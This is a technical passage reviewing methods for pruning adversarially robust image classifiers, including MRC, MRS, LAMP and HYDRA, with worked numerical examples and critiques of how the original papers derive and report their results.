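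Finding the maximum exactly would require a new attack on the images after every change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues instead attack the trained network once, store the attacked images, and use gradient ascent on the layer's weights to raise the loss on those images. With ten-step PGD as the attack, this avoids about ten gradient calculations per update.

They computed the scores for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This network has a first layer followed by four groups of layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Each group has two blocks of two layers. The least critical layer was the second layer of the second block in group two, where the worst change they found added 0.09 to the robust loss. For the first layer of the second block in group four, the worst change added 12.94. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, adding 12.94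 divides that probability by about 400,000 on a typical image, while adding 0.09 divides it by 1.1.

Changing the first of these layers lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while changing the second lowered it by about 53 points, from 53.6% to almost zero. Changing another layer in group four caused the same drop but gave a different MRC. MRC can keep rising after nearly every answer is wrong, because the network can become more confident in its wrong answers. Differences between the highest MRC values may therefore correspond to little difference in robust accuracy.

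### Fine-tuning the least critical layer

Zhu and colleagues did not use MRC to prune. They used it to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs, with a method called Robust Critical Fine-Tuning (RiFT):

1. Compute the MRC of every layer and choose the layer with the lowest score.
2. Fine-tune that layer on clean images and leave the others alone.
3. Try a series of points on the straight line between the old and new weights. Keep the point with the best clean accuracy, provided that its robust accuracy is no more than 0.1 points below the original.

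They compared this with fine-tuning other parts of the same ResNet-18:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| The least critical | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| The two least critical | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| The five least critical | 83.70% | 52.35% |
| The most critical | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Every choice of what to fine-tune raised clean accuracy by about two points, but only fine-tuning the least critical layer did so without reducing robustness. The comparison isn't quite even, because the other results break the rule in step 3 and so appear not to have been selected the same way. However, Zhu and colleagues also plotted the points along each line, and found that only fine-tuning the least critical layer preserved robustness there too. They say that fine-tuning a critical layer doesn't necessarily do harm,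 because MRC describes the worst change and fine-tuning may make a better one.

Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together reduced robustness as much as fine-tuning the single most critical one. Zhu and colleagues explain that each layer's score applies only when the other layers stay fixed, so it can't predict the effect of changing two together. They suggest extending the definition to groups of layers. Pruning usually changes nearly every layer, so the problem is worse for a pruning method that relies on one score per layer.

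### How MRS works

Bai and colleagues introduced MRS in October 2024 and revised their paper in March 2025. They cite MRC as earlier work, and their score is essentially the version of MRC with stored images. What changed was the purpose, since they use the scores to prune sensitive layers lightly and the rest heavily. The computation goes as follows:

1. Attack the dense network once, store the adversarial examples, and record the average loss on them.
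2. Copy the network and freeze all its layers except one.
3. For each batch of stored examples, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights $W$, and take a step that raises the loss: $W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\nabla_W L_{\text{adv}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. If the weights have moved further from their original values $W_0$ than $\rho\|W_0\|$, shrink the change to that length and keep its direction.
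5. After several passes over the examples, measure the average loss again. The layer's MRS is the new loss minus the original one.
6. Repeat the procedure for the next layer, starting from a fresh copy of the dense network.

Bai and colleagues give 8/255, or about 0.031, as an example of the limit $\rho$. With this limit, a layer whose weights have a norm of 10 can move by at most 0.31. If the ascent moves the weights by 0.5, step 4 multiplies the change by 0.63. The value 8/255 is a common perturbation budget for images, but the argument for MRS includes no specific reason to use it as the limit for weights.

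| | MRC | MRS |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | Adversarially trained | Apparently trained on clean images only |
| Stored examples | Ten-step PGD | FGSM at 2/255 in the first version |
| Largest change to a layer | 10% of its norm | About 3% of its norm |
| Use of the scores | To choose one layer to fine-tune | To set a pruning ratio for every layer |

The difference between the dense networks matters because a naturally trained network has little robustness to preserve. A dense ResNet in the revised version scored only about 11% under AutoAttack. When the stored examples already fool the network, MRS mostly measures how much more confident the network can become in its wrong predictions. The pruned network gets most of its robustness later, from adversarial fine-tuning, and the layers that matter then may differ from those that mattered when Bai and colleagues computed the scores.

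The pseudocode in the first version also has a sign error. It defines the quantity to increase as the negative of the loss, so a program that followed it literally would make the network better at classifying the stored examples. The main text gives the correct direction, so the error is probably only in the write-up.

The true maximum rise can never be negative, because leaving the weights unchanged is always allowed. A negative score therefore means that the search failed, perhaps because its steps were too large. Bai and colleagues replace scores of zero or below with a tiny positive number such as $10^{-6}$, which ranks the layer among the least sensitive in the network and could lead to heavy pruning.

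### Old examples for changed weights

Both scores use adversarial examples made before the weights changed, but an attacker would look for new ones that work against the changed network. If the original attack found the worst image within each budget, the scores may understate the damage but cannot overstate it, because the worst image for the new weights is at least as harmful as the old one.

For very small weight changes, it hardly matters whether the attacker adjusts the stored images. As long as each image is the worst within its budget, the robust loss at first rises at the same rate either way. Adversarial training relies on the same fact when it updates the weights on images from an attack that has already finished. The agreement weakens as the weights move further. A change that divides the correct class's probability by about 400,000 on a typical image is not small in this sense,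 even if the change's norm is at most 10% of the layer's norm.

MRS has a lower limit, which helps, but the first version uses adversarial examples from FGSM, which takes a single step and often misses the worst image. The loss on these examples may therefore rise at a different rate from the robust loss, which would matter most if it changed the layers' sensitivity ranking. Recomputing the attack once for each layer's final weights would check for this and take little compute.

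### A small change is not a removal

A more basic problem with MRS than its old examples is that pruning makes far larger changes than the score covers. A layer's squared norm is the sum of its channels' squared norms, so if all the channels have equal norms, removing a share $q$ of them removes the same share of the layer's squared norm. The size of the change is then $\sqrt{q}$ times the layer's norm.

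| Change to a layer of equal-norm channels | Size relative to the layer's norm |
|---|---|
| Limit in MRS | 3% |
| Removing one channel of 512 | 4% |
| Limit in MRC | 10% |
| Removing 10% of the channels | 32% |
| Removing 50% of the channels | 71% |
| Removing 80% of the channels | 89% |

Removing even a single channel from the widest layer of ResNet-18 exceeds the MRS limit. Channels in real layers differ in size, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest first, which makes the change smaller. In a layer with channel norms of 10, 2, 1 and 1, removing the last two changes the weights by 14%, which is still more than four times the limit. Removing a channel also deletes the weights that used it in the next layer, but MRS leaves those weights unchanged.

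A score measured close to the original weights could rank the layers wrongly, because the loss may not keep rising in proportion as the weights move further away. One layer's loss can climb steeply and then level off, while another's stays flat over the first 3% and then climbs steeply. Pruning guided by MRS would protect the first layer and remove weights from the second.

The direction of the change also differs, because MRS looks for the most harmful change to a layer, whereas a pruning method tries to pick the channels whose removal does the least harm. Suppose a layer has ten channels of equal norm, nine of which have no effect on the next layer. Removing those nine would do no harm. But the gradient ascent can concentrate the whole permitted change on the one useful channel and change it by 10% of its own norm, since the limit depends on the norm of the entire layer. Without the nine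 useless channels, it could change the useful one by only 3%. The redundant channels therefore raise the layer's score, and a rule that prunes high-scoring layers lightly would protect them.

This objection applies less to MRC's original use. Fine-tuning one layer with a small learning rate makes a modest change in a direction nobody knows beforehand, so it makes sense to worry about the worst modest change. The older rewinding test replaced a whole layer at once, a change closer in size to pruning, although a layer with random weights still passes on some information.

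One way to measure a layer's sensitivity is to remove some of its channels and measure the loss. In 2016, Li and colleagues pruned one layer of VGG-16 at a time, at several ratios, and measured clean accuracy without retraining. They then pruned the less sensitive layers. To adapt this to robustness, one would remove, say, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a layer's channels, using the same criterion as the final pruning, and measure the robust loss each time. This would give a curve for each layer rather than a single number, showing where the loss begins to climb.

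Saving computation is a poor reason to prefer MRS to testing pruned layers directly. Testing four pruning ratios on stored adversarial examples takes four forward passes over the data per layer and no gradients with respect to the weights, while the gradient ascent for MRS takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Attacking each pruned version afresh with ten-step PGD would take roughly four times as much computation as the ascent, but a sample of the training images would probably be enough. The experiments in the first version of Bai and colleagues' paper don't compare MRS with such a test, so they don't show how well MRS predicts the damage from pruning.

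A removal test has weaknesses too. It tests the layers one at a time, so it can't show how the damage combines when pruning shrinks them all. It also measures the loss before fine-tuning, which might repair one layer's damage much more easily than another's. But at least it measures the effect of the operation the engineer intends to perform.

### Early layers or late ones?

Bai and colleagues plotted the MRS of each layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Deeper layers generally had higher scores on all three datasets, and the differences were large enough to need a logarithmic scale. They concluded that the pattern comes largely from the architecture and not from the dataset. The similar results on three sets of small images support the claim that the dataset matters little, but the plots can't establish that the architecture is responsible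 because they cover only one network design.

In the pruned ResNet-18 printed in the first version, the first layer kept 12 of 64 filters, and all the layers in the first two groups kept about a fifth, the minimum allowed. In group three, the first layer of the second block kept 251 of 256. In group four, the first layers of the two blocks kept 483 and 417 of 512. The second layer of each block also kept only a fifth, but this is weaker evidence about its score because its output is added to a shortcut that skips the block, so several layers have to keep matching channels.

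Lee, Kim and Ro came to a different conclusion in *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022). They estimated how much removing each individual weight would raise the robust loss and reported that the first layer's weights are especially sensitive to adversarial examples. Taken at face value, their result is a reason not to cut the first layer from 64 filters to 12.

Where the sensitive layers are seems to depend more on the kind of score than on the training. Lee and colleagues pruned adversarially trained networks, which might explain the difference, but Zhu and colleagues also started from an adversarially trained network, and both layers they single out for wiping out its robustness are in the last group.

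The number of weights probably explains much of the difference. For a very small limit, the most harmful change simply follows the gradient, and the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{MRS}_i \approx \rho\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W L_{\text{adv}}\| = \rho\, n\, w\, g$$

where $n$ is the number of weights in the layer, $w$ their typical size, and $g$ the typical size of the gradient for one weight (both as root mean squares). The product $wg$ is a rough measure of how much a single weight matters. MRS multiplies it by $n$, so it behaves like a total for the layer, while Lee and colleagues' score describes the weights one by one.

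In ResNet-18, MRS and MRS per weight can easily rank layers in opposite orders. The first layer has 64 × 3 × 9 = 1,728 weights, and a typical layer in the last group has 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296, about 1,365 times as many. If the late layer's MRS were 100 times as high, the average weight in the first layer would still matter almost 14 times as much. A high MRS per weight in the first layer would not be surprising, because the whole attack passes through those few weights and each of them acts at 1,024 positions in the image, compared with 16 in the last group.

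MRC offers some support for this reading. The least critical layer that Zhu and colleagues found has 147,456 weights, while the first layer has only 1,728. If they scored every layer, as their procedure requires, the first layer's MRC is at least as high in total and at least 85 times as high per weight. But the number of weights doesn't determine the score on its own, because smaller layers scored higher than the least critical one.

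In removal tests on VGG-16, Li and colleagues found that the late layers with 512 filters were among the easiest to prune, as was the first layer. They used a different architecture, trained it on clean images and measured clean accuracy, so their findings don't directly contradict the MRS results, but they show that a late layer can have many filters to spare. Later layers also tolerated large changes in the rewinding test. A layer with many redundant filters can therefore survive a large removal and still have a high MRS, as the ten-channel example suggests.

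An engineer deciding what to prune needs to know how much robust loss rises for each weight or operation removed, which neither a layer's total nor its average per weight quite measures. When pruning single weights, leaving the first layer of ResNet-18 untouched barely reduces the savings, because it holds only 0.015% of the network's 11.17 million weights. The savings shrink more when pruning whole filters, because the shortcuts in the first group force other layers to match the first layer's width. In Bai and colleagues' pruned ResNet-18, keeping all 64 channels along that path, with the other widths unchanged, would have lowered the FLOPs reduction from 90.7% to about 86%.

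## From layer scores to pruning ratios

Pruning requires converting each layer's MRS score into a pruning ratio, the share of the layer's channels to remove. Bai and colleagues give two rules for this, which produce very different networks. The main text of their paper uses the inverse of each score. The pseudocode in the first version and an appendix to the revised version use each score's distance from the mean.

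To illustrate the difference, suppose a network has four layers with MRS values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3, and the target $r_g$ is to remove 50% of the channels. Each layer should lose between $r_{\min}$ = 10% and $r_{\max}$ = 80% of its channels. Bai and colleagues also use 80% as the upper limit in their experiments.

### Inverse scores

The rule in the main text sets the pruning ratio of layer $i$ to

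$$p_i=\min\left(r_g\cdot\frac{1/(\mathrm{MRS}_i+\delta)}{\sum_j 1/(\mathrm{MRS}_j+\delta)},\ r_{\max}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is the layer's share of the sum of all the inverse scores.

| MRS | Inverse | Share of the sum | Pruning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 54.7% | 27.4% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 27.4% | 13.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 13.7% | 6.8% |
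| 1.3 | 0.77 | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The least sensitive layer loses the most, as intended, but the ratios average only 12.5%. The shares add up to 100%, so the ratios add up to 50%, but their average should be 50%. The rule therefore gives an average equal to the target divided by the number of layers. In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, a 50% target would give an average ratio below 4%. The upper limit also has no effect, because no ratio can exceed the target.

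Multiplying every ratio by the number of layers would correct the average, but the first layer would then have to lose 109% of its channels. Capping that layer at 80% lowers the average to 43%, so the other layers would have to make up the difference.

Bai and colleagues probably did not use this rule in their experiments. Its ratios can't add up to more than 100%, so two layers can't both lose 80% of their channels unless the program applies the rule repeatedly. But in the pruned ResNet-18 printed in the first version, every layer in the first two groups lost about 80%. The appendix to the revised version also describes its own rule as a replacement for the inverse scores.

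### Distance from the mean

The appendix rule works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean MRS from each layer's MRS.
2. Divide these deviations by the largest of their absolute values, which puts them between −1 and 1. Call the results $\Delta_i$.
3. Set $p_i = r_g-\Delta_i\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$.
4. Raise any ratio below the minimum to the minimum, and lower any ratio above the maximum to the maximum.
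5. Multiply all the ratios by the same factor, so that their average equals the target.

The mean in the example is 0.5 and the largest deviation is 0.8.

| MRS | $\Delta_i$ | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 85% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.2 | −0.375 | 76% | 76% | 68% |
| 0.4 | −0.125 | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| 1.3 | 1 | −20% | 10% | 9% |
| Average | 0 | 50% | 56% | 50% |

This rule meets the target, but the last layer ends up below the 10% minimum because step 5 rescales the ratios after step 4 has enforced the limits. Rescaling can also push ratios above the upper limit. With the same scores and a target of 70%, the first two layers lose 90% of their channels and the third loses 89%. With a target of 80%, the rule gives a ratio of 102% for each of the first three layers, so a literal implementation would remove all their channels. The ResNet-18 in the first version lost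 52 of the 64 filters in its first layer, or 81%. Either rescaling or rounding could explain why this is slightly above the limit.

Shifting the ratios before enforcing the limits would avoid the problem. In the example, lowering all the ratios from step 3 by ten percentage points and then applying the limits gives 75%, 66%, 49% and 10%, which average 50%. For other scores, a program could try different shifts until the average matched the target, as long as the target lay between the limits.

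The two rules also react differently to extreme scores. The inverse rule depends heavily on the smallest score. If the gradient ascent fails in one layer and Bai and colleagues' safeguard replaces its score with $10^{-6}$, that layer receives nearly all of the 50% and the others lose almost nothing. The appendix rule depends heavily on the largest score. For scores of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 100, it gives ratios of 64%, 64%, 63% and 9%. It protects the last layer but hardly distinguishes between the other three, although their scores differ by up to a factor of 100.

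The MRS of ResNet-18's layers varies so widely that the appendix rule may do little more than separate a few protected layers from the rest. Taking the logarithm of the scores first would preserve more of the differences between layers. Whether a layer with ten times the score should have a much lower pruning ratio has to be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the definition of MRS.

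### What an average of 50% leaves open

Even a rule that meets its target exactly does not determine how small or fast the network becomes. The appendix rule averages over layers, so a layer with 64 channels counts as much as one with 512. If the average ratio for these two layers is 50%, pruning 80% of the narrow layer and 20% of the wide one removes 27% of their combined channels, while swapping the ratios removes 73%.

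Sparsity and FLOPs can vary even when the number of channels removed stays the same. In the earlier example of layers A and B, with eight filters each, removing eight of the 16 filters can give any of these results:

| Removed from A | Removed from B | Sparsity | FLOPs reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| 75% | 25% | 79% | 77% |

Removing filters from layer A saves more computation than removing them from layer B, because A has the larger output and also supplies B's inputs. A rule that prunes early layers heavily therefore tends to save more computation than you would expect from its average pruning ratio.

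An engineer who needs a particular FLOPs reduction can adjust the target and recompute the layer widths until the network meets it. This takes no training, since the FLOPs depend only on the widths. Bai and colleagues calculate the FLOPs reduction after pruning, but the networks they compare match only roughly. On CIFAR-10, their lighter pruning of ResNet-18 cut FLOPs by 55.63% with MRS and 51.60% without it. For MobileViT-xs, a small network that combines convolution with attention, the reductions were 59.38% with MRS and 63.25% without. The mismatch disadvantages MRS on ResNet-18 and favours it on MobileViT-xs. The revised version of the paper also labels the same two figures, 52.56% and 74.47%, as sparsity in one table and as FLOPs reduction in others.

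### How many channels, and which ones

The ratio only determines how many channels a layer loses. If layer $i$ has $k_i$ channels, the program removes $p_i k_i$ of them, rounded down, and a second score decides which ones. Bai and colleagues mainly use magnitude, which adds up the squares of all the weights in a channel:

$$I_j^{\text{mag}}=\sum_{w\in\text{channel }j} w^2$$

The Taylor criterion also takes account of the gradient:

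$$I_j^{\text{Taylor}}=\sum_{w\in\text{channel }j}\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so for small weights the loss changes by about $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$. Magnitude pruning and Taylor pruning can disagree about which channel to remove. Suppose one channel has two weights of 0.5, each with a gradient of 0.01, and another has two weights of 0.1, each with a gradient of 0.2. The magnitude scores are 0.5 and 0.02, so magnitude pruning removes the second channel. The Taylor scores are 0.01 and 0.04, so Taylor pruning removes the first.

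The Taylor score adds absolute values, so it is an upper limit on the first-order change in the loss. If removing one weight would raise the loss by 0.03 and removing another would lower it by 0.03, removing both should change it very little, but the score is 0.06. Pruning by this score can therefore keep channels whose effects cancel out.

Bai and colleagues also divide each channel's score by the mean score in its layer, to make scores comparable across layers. Once MRS has set the ratios, this doesn't change which channels are pruned, because dividing all the scores in a layer by the same number leaves their order unchanged. It would matter if a single threshold were applied across layers.

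The magnitude criterion does not use adversarial examples, and neither does the Taylor criterion if its gradient comes from the ordinary loss. In these cases, MRPF uses robustness to decide how many channels to remove from each layer, but not which ones. A channel that is crucial under attack but has small weights can still be removed from a sensitive layer, although the layer's low pruning ratio makes this less likely.

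### Ratios guided by the neural tangent kernel

In 2025, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues, in *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, proposed another source of layer ratios, the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output $f(x,\theta)$, this kernel compares the gradients for two images:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta)$$

The product describes how much a small training step on one image changes the output for the other. It is a sum over all the weights, so it splits into one part per layer, and a pruning method could try to preserve the layers that contribute most.

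Yadulla and colleagues name their method after this kernel but do not compute it. They obtain class probabilities from each intermediate layer and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these and the network's final probabilities. The method treats layers with a small divergence as less important and prunes them harder. But the closer a layer is to the end of the network, the more its probabilities should resemble the final ones. The method is therefore likely to prune deep layers hard whether or not they matter for robustness, whereas MRS tends to protect the deep layers of ResNet-18.

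The formula for the ratios is also incomplete. It divides the total number of filters to remove among the layers in proportion to a quantity $p_i$ that Yadulla and colleagues never define. If $p_i$ were the divergence itself, the most important layers would lose the most filters, which contradicts their description.

The paper reports higher robust accuracy than three other pruning methods at every FLOPs level, under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. It gives these results only as plots, and each point shows the best result during training. The abstract lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the test data, but the experiments use Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The competing methods also choose filters differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layer ratios. The results are not evidence for using the neural tangent kernel, because the method doesn't use it.

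### Uniform ratios and layer collapse

Rules that ignore robustness take less computation, so a robustness score is worth computing only if it outperforms them. One such rule removes the same share of weights from every layer and needs no score. Of the 26 adversarial pruning methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues, 11 do this. The rule can't empty a layer by accident, but it prunes a layer with many redundant weights as heavily as one with none.

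A global threshold on weight size lets the pruning ratio differ between layers, but it can remove every weight in a layer whose weights are all small. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) calls this layer collapse and shows that it makes accuracy drop suddenly. In a network without shortcuts, an empty layer passes on no information about the image, so the network gives every image the same answer. An attacker can't change that answer, but the network is useless. Fine-tuning can't repair the layer, because the mask keeps the removed weights at zero. A shortcut around the empty layer, as in a ResNet, can still carry the signal.

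The paper compares two limits on the compression ratio, which is the original number of weights divided by the number left. Maximum compression is the highest ratio possible without emptying a layer, reached when each layer has one weight left. Critical compression is the highest ratio a particular pruning method reaches before it empties a layer. The paper proposes that the two should always be equal, but in its experiments only its own method, SynFlow, achieved this.

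### LAMP

Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP) keeps the global threshold but rescales the weights' scores within each layer. Its formula appears in *Layer-adaptive Structured Pruning Guided by Latency* (2023), which extends the method from single weights towards structured pruning. With the weights of a layer in order of increasing absolute value,

$$\mathrm{score}(u;W)=\frac{W[u]^2}{\sum_{v\ge u}W[v]^2}$$

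The denominator includes the weight and all larger weights in its layer. The score is therefore the share of the layer's remaining squared norm that is lost by removing this weight after all the smaller ones. The program computes the score for every weight in the network and removes the lowest-scoring weights until it reaches the target sparsity.

For example, take two layers with four weights each:

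| Layer X weight | LAMP score | Layer Y weight | LAMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At 50% sparsity, a global threshold on the weights removes all four weights from Y and none from X, while LAMP removes three from Y and one from X. Multiplying all of Y's weights by 100 would make the global threshold remove all four weights from X instead, but it would not change any LAMP score. LAMP removes more weights from Y because Y's largest weight is much larger than its other three.

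*Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020), which introduced LAMP, points out that the largest weight in each layer always has a score of 1, the highest possible. At least one weight therefore survives in every layer. In the example, the plain threshold empties Y with the fourth removal, so its critical compression is 8/5, or 1.6. LAMP can continue until two weights are left, which is the maximum compression of 4. This guarantee is weak, though, because a layer with a single weight can pass on very little.

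The reasoning behind LAMP concerns how pruning one layer changes the output of the whole network. The earlier layers scale the signal that reaches the pruned layer, and the later ones scale the error that leaves it. In a ReLU network without constant terms, this gives the bound

$$\|\text{output change}\|\le\frac{\|W_i-\widetilde W_i\|}{\|W_i\|}\;\Big(\prod_j\|W_j\|\Big)\,\|x\|$$

where $\widetilde W_i$ is the pruned version of layer $i$. The product runs over all the layers and is the same whichever one the program prunes, so only the first factor, the relative change to the layer, affects the comparison.

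LAMP thus treats equal relative changes as equally harmful in every layer, an assumption that MRS gives reason to doubt. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of ResNet-18, weight changes capped at the same relative size raised the robust loss far more in some layers than in others. But these were the most harmful changes they could find, and pruning the smallest weights may not produce such large differences between layers.

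### LAMP under AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues tested whether LAMP's choice of ratios also preserves robustness. They pruned individual weights from CIFAR-10 networks by magnitude, with and without LAMP, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Without LAMP, they apparently removed the same share of weights from every layer.

| Network | Sparsity | Magnitude | Magnitude with LAMP | Gain |
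|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 39.69% | 42.19% | 2.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 37.57% | 39.94% | 2.37 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 30.04% | 36.98% | 6.94 |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 35.54% | 40.12% | 4.58 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 32.47% | 37.81% | 5.34 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 27.52% | 33.07% | 5.55 |

LAMP helped in all six cases. On ResNet-18 it helped most at 99% sparsity, possibly because the early layers are small. Removing 99% of the weights in ResNet-18's first layer leaves 17 weights for 64 filters, so at least 47 filters have no weights left. A rule that can prune this layer less than the others can do so with almost no loss of overall sparsity.

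When Piras and colleagues compared pruning methods, magnitude pruning with LAMP was more robust than two to five of the ten specialised methods for pruning single weights, depending on the network and sparsity. Two of those ten, MAD and RST, performed well below their published results in this comparison. Of the other eight, LAMP beat one to three. The two methods that optimise the ratio of each layer stayed above 40% robust accuracy even at 99% sparsity, well ahead of LAMP. These results support a weaker version of the paper's conclusion that simple methods can often surpass complex ones if they allow different ratios in different layers.

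Still, LAMP recovered between two and seven points of robust accuracy in this test using only weight sizes, without images, attacks or gradients. Beating a uniform ratio is therefore not enough to show that a robustness score such as MRS gains useful information from a layer's sensitivity to attack. A fairer test of MRS would compare it with a version of LAMP for whole channels, at the same FLOPs reduction and with the same fine-tuning.

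## Scoring individual weights by their effect on the robust loss

In MRPF, robustness determines how many channels each layer loses, but not which ones. Other methods use the robust loss to choose which individual weights to remove. The most common criterion in the survey by Piras and colleagues is a computed or learned importance score, which 11 of the 26 adversarial pruning methods use to rank weights or filters.

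### First- and second-order saliency

The saliency of a weight is an estimate of how much the loss would change without it. One way to define it is to multiply the weight $w_k$ by a gate $c_k$, which is one while the weight is present and zero after its removal. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}\Big|_{c_k=1}=w_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}$$

This first-order saliency is the product that the Taylor criterion adds up over a channel. Verdenius, Stol and Forré (2020) point out in *Pruning via Iterative Ranking of Sensitivity Statistics* that dividing the saliency by the loss gives an elasticity, the percentage change in the loss for a 1% change in the weight. Most weights in their networks had elasticities close to zero.

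The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in one gate while all the other weights stay fixed. After many weights are removed, some that used to matter little may become essential. Verdenius and colleagues therefore prune in rounds and recompute the saliencies each time. To reach 90% sparsity, for example, they first prune to 50%, 70%, 80% and 85%. They use the loss on clean images, but the same calculation works on adversarial examples.

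Trained networks pose a further problem. Training ends near a point where the average gradient is zero, so a weight can have a small first-order saliency even if the network needs it. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from around 1990, uses second derivatives instead. It estimates that removing $w_k$ alone raises the loss by

$$\Delta L_k\approx\tfrac12 H_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $H_{kk}$ measures how sharply the loss curves as $w_k$ changes. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.0125, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a saliency of 0.05. Magnitude pruning would remove the wrong one.

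The formula ignores interactions between weights, which can be large. Suppose two weights are 1 and −1, each has a curvature of 2, and the Hessian entry that links them is 1.9. Removing either one raises the loss by 1, but removing both raises it by only 0.1, because their effects mostly cancel. If both weights are 1 instead, removing both raises the loss by 3.9. Adding the two saliencies gives 2 in both cases. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a later method, uses the full Hessian and estimates the rise in loss after the other weights have adjusted to the removal. In this example, it lowers each weight's saliency from 1 to about 0.1.

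### HYDRA: learning the scores

HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, learns a score for each weight by gradient descent on the robust loss. It works as follows:

1. Adversarially train the dense network and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a starting score proportional to the weight itself, $s_k=\sqrt{6/n_{\text{in}}}\;w_k/\max|w|$. The maximum is the largest absolute weight in the layer, and $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs that feed one output value.
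3. For each batch of images, keep only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values in their layer. Attack the resulting sparse network and compute its loss.
4. Update all the scores to lower this loss, including those of the removed weights. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20 passes over the training data.
5. Fix the mask and fine-tune the surviving weights with adversarial training, starting from their original values.

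In a layer with 64 input channels and 3 × 3 filters, $n_{\text{in}}$ is 576 and $\sqrt{6/n_{\text{in}}}$ is about 0.1. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.05 starts with a score of 0.01. All the scores in a layer are scaled by the same factor, so the first mask is the same as the one from magnitude pruning with equal pruning ratios.

Choosing the top scores blocks the gradient. A small change to a score has no effect unless it moves the weight across the cut-off, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is to make the real yes-or-no choice in the forward pass but to pretend in the backward pass that the mask entry equals the absolute score. If $u_k$ is the weight the sparse network actually uses, either $w_k$ or zero, this gives

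$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial |s_k|}\;\leftarrow\; w_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}$$

This is the first-order saliency again. A removed weight also has a gradient, because the program still computes the signal that would have passed through it and how the loss depends on the unit it would have reached.

For example, the weight of 0.05 might start out removed because the cut-off in its layer is 0.0125. Suppose the gradient with respect to $u_k$ is −0.2, so restoring the connection would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.001 to the score. After three updates the score is 0.013, so the weight returns and replaces the lowest-scoring weight still in the layer. HYDRA thus adds up first-order saliencies over thousands of batches, recomputing them for the current mask and with new attacks. The gradients only approximate the effect of removing a connection, which can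 differ from the effect of a small change to it.

Sehwag and colleagues tested HYDRA on the same VGG-16 that they had pruned by magnitude, which started at 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy under PGD. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, after fine-tuning:

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
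| Learned scores, random start | 75.3% / 44.9% | 72.4% / 42.1% | 66.3% / 36.5% |
| Magnitude | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grows from 1.8 points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity to 7.6 points at 99%. Much of the benefit depends on initializing the scores from the weights' sizes. With random initialization, the learned scores did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. Three other random initializations gave results within a point of the one in the table. The final masks left out nearly all the very small weights, as magnitude pruning does, and differed from it mainly by keeping some moderately small weights and dropping some larger ones.

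At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's network had 35.8% robust accuracy before fine-tuning, more than the magnitude-pruned network had after fine-tuning. The search for the mask took 20 epochs, compared with 100 each for the initial training and the fine-tuning, and even five epochs of searching brought large gains. However, Sehwag and colleagues saw little benefit until they used about 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, for the search.

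HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Sehwag and colleagues imposed this rule to stop the search from pruning mainly the large fully connected layers. HYDRA uses robustness to choose which weights to remove but not how many to remove from each layer, which makes it close to the opposite of MRPF. HARP, a later method, learns both.

Removing whole filters did far more damage than removing individual weights, and HYDRA's scoring prevented only a small part of it. Removing half of VGG-16's filters by magnitude reduced robust accuracy from about 51% to 34.7%, while HYDRA reached 38.0%.

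### Masking Adversarial Damage

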